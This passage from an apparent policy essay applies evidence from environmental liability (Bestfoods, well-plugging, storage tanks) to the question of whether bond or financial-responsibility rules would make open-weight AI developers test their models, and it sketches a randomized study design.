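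Such a premium is harder to set for an AI model than for a tank. Insurers knew that old steel tanks rust, and Michigan alone had more than 1,500 leaks a year to learn from. Tank owners also came back to renew their policies, so the AI developer most like them is a small company that plans to release a series of models and needs cover for each one.

### Factories with parent companies

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court limited when a parent company must pay to clean up a subsidiary's pollution under the Superfund law. The parent was liable only if it had run the polluting site itself, rather than just controlling the subsidiary, or if a court had grounds to disregard the subsidiary's separate legal identity. Some lower courts had already protected parents in this way, so the ruling changed the law in only part of the country.

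Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to compare subsidiaries' plants before and after the ruling. Where parent companies gained protection, toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent relative to plants elsewhere. Those plants invested less in reducing pollution and did not increase production.

Earlier drafts help rule out other explanations. In November 2018, Akey and Appel reported that companies had not simply moved pollution from one plant to another. In another version, they found that the affected subsidiaries were 12 to 25 per cent less likely to take certain steps to reduce pollution. Investors seem to have understood what the ruling was worth, as the March 2018 draft found that it raised the share prices of the most exposed parents by more than 1 per cent. Two of these versions put the rise in emissions at 10 per cent, so the published estimate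 is more cautious.

The comparison assumes that both groups of plants would otherwise have followed similar paths. It also concerns routine emissions, and companies might treat a rare disaster differently. Still, it is good evidence that the amount a company can lose affects how careful it is, even when it is rich.

This finding applies to firms like Amazon or Nvidia. A rich firm could make itself judgment-proof for the cost of the legal paperwork to set up a subsidiary. In the running example, the test saves a firm with $100 million twice what it costs. If the firm published the model through a subsidiary with $1 million, and victims could sue only the subsidiary, the test would save it only $10,000.

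The result could also apply to a funder that directs a collective's work, much as a parent company controls its subsidiary's budget and managers. It is consistent with the evidence that American factories polluted more once their lenders faced less liability. Lawmakers can learn little from it about donors who have no say in a collective's work or volunteers who have no sponsor.

### Small firms in dangerous trades

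A large company can also avoid liability by giving its most dangerous work to a small, separate firm. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) examines this for hazards such as workplace chemicals that cause disease long after exposure. By the time workers fall ill, the small firm may have closed, and it would have had few assets anyway.

American liability rules for hazardous work became tougher in the 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins linked the change to a rise in the number of small corporations entering risky industries, and suggested that large companies were divesting hazardous work to protect their assets.

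Later researchers have questioned this explanation. Boomhower objects that comparisons across industries cannot separate the effect of liability from other differences between them. After liability rises, new firms may also enter a hazardous industry for ordinary market reasons, even if all of them could pay for the harm they cause, so their entry alone does not prove that anyone was avoiding liability.

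*Accidents Waiting to Happen* examined toxic releases in American states that adopted strict liability for pollution at different times. Strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily growing in number. If so, researchers looking for attempts to avoid liability should track which firms do the dangerous work rather than count new firms.

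*Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) studies oil and gas wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. According to NBER, about 8 per cent of wells changed operators in a typical year. Wells that earned little were the most likely to be sold, and often went to firms smaller than the seller. Five years after a sale, non-producing wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar wells that had not changed hands, and those sold to small firms were the least likely to have been plugged.

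Some of these sales have an innocent explanation, since a small operator with low costs can keep a poor well going for longer. Wells produced about as much after a sale as wells that stayed with their owners. But lower costs do not explain why the buyers plugged fewer of them. The states had bond rules during much of this period, though the University of Michigan's Ford School says the required sums are often too low to make companies plug their wells.

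The main warning for AI is that a rich firm could train a capable model and leave a thinly funded company or collective to adapt it and publish the weights. Gradients made its own version of Covenant-72B, but there is no sign that anyone arranged this to avoid liability. A deliberate arrangement might look much the same from outside, so a court would need to find out who paid for the work and who chose to release it.

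### Moving abroad or publishing anonymously

The results from wells, tanks and factories may not carry over to open-weight AI, mainly because its developers can more easily move or hide. A Texas producer that would not post a bond could not take its wells to another state. It had to sell them or shut them down, and researchers could see which it had done from public records. A collective of developers can publish model weights from almost anywhere, under any name, in minutes.

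Suppose a hundred collectives each release an untested model every year, with $2 million of expected harm per model. Under a new bond rule, 70 of them test their models, which halves the expected harm from those models. The other 30 publish untested models anonymously or from abroad. Total expected harm falls from $200 million to $130 million. A researcher who looked only at registered developers would put the new total at $70 million and credit the rule with almost twice its real effect.

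Even with this much evasion, the rule does some good. It could do harm if it also drove careful developers into hiding. With no reputation to protect, they might stop testing, and outsiders who found a dangerous flaw would have no one to warn.

The number of developers who would hide their identities probably depends on why they release models. A founder who wants recognition, a research job or another grant would lose most of that reward by publishing anonymously, while a contributor who wants crypto tokens can collect them under a pseudonym.

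Releases could also shift abroad without any developer moving. If an American rule stopped some collectives from publishing, their users could download Chinese models instead, and the developers of those models would not be subject to the rule. In Texas, by contrast, most of the lost production went to larger firms that were subject to the same rule and had better environmental records.

Recent events in AI offer only indirect evidence. Covenant AI left Bittensor over money and control, not the law. Many Bittensor contributors were known only by their accounts, but the network already operated that way, so this cannot be a response to a bond rule.

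Meta took a different course with Llama 4 in 2025, withholding rights to the multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people and companies based in the European Union. It kept its name on the release and did not relocate. Most rich firms would probably react the same way to a rule they disliked.

The clearest example of movement is the shift of models from Civitai to Hugging Face after Civitai's ban. Users only had to find another website, which is much easier than finding another country or giving up a public identity. None of these developers or users had to prove that they could pay for harm, so a legislature cannot infer from their behaviour how many would leave or hide if it required such proof.

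### A study that would settle the question

The best test would be to introduce a requirement for some developers before others. Texas did this by staggering its requirement by licence date, but the method would fail for AI if developers knew their dates in advance, because a group could publish its weights the day before. A government could instead have developers register before training, then pick half of them by lot to post a bond that they forfeit if they skip a safety test. The rest would carry on as before.

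Researchers could measure how many developers ran a genuine test before release, without having to wait for disasters. If 20 per cent did so without a bond and 40 per cent with one, a study with about 80 developers in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. There may not be 160 open collectives, so the study would probably have to include small companies.

The lottery would not show how many developers had refused to register. To find out, researchers would have to start at least a year before the rule began, looking for new models on hosting sites and file-sharing networks around the world, including models that nobody claims, and testing each for dangerous abilities. Comparing a model's weights with those of known models could show what it was built from, and sometimes suggest who built it.

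The experience of Texas and Michigan would be a good guide for AI if dangerous, untested models became rarer across registered, anonymous and foreign releases. If they became rarer only among registered developers, while anonymous and foreign releases rose by about the same number, requiring developers to prove they could pay would have changed where the models came from without making them safer.
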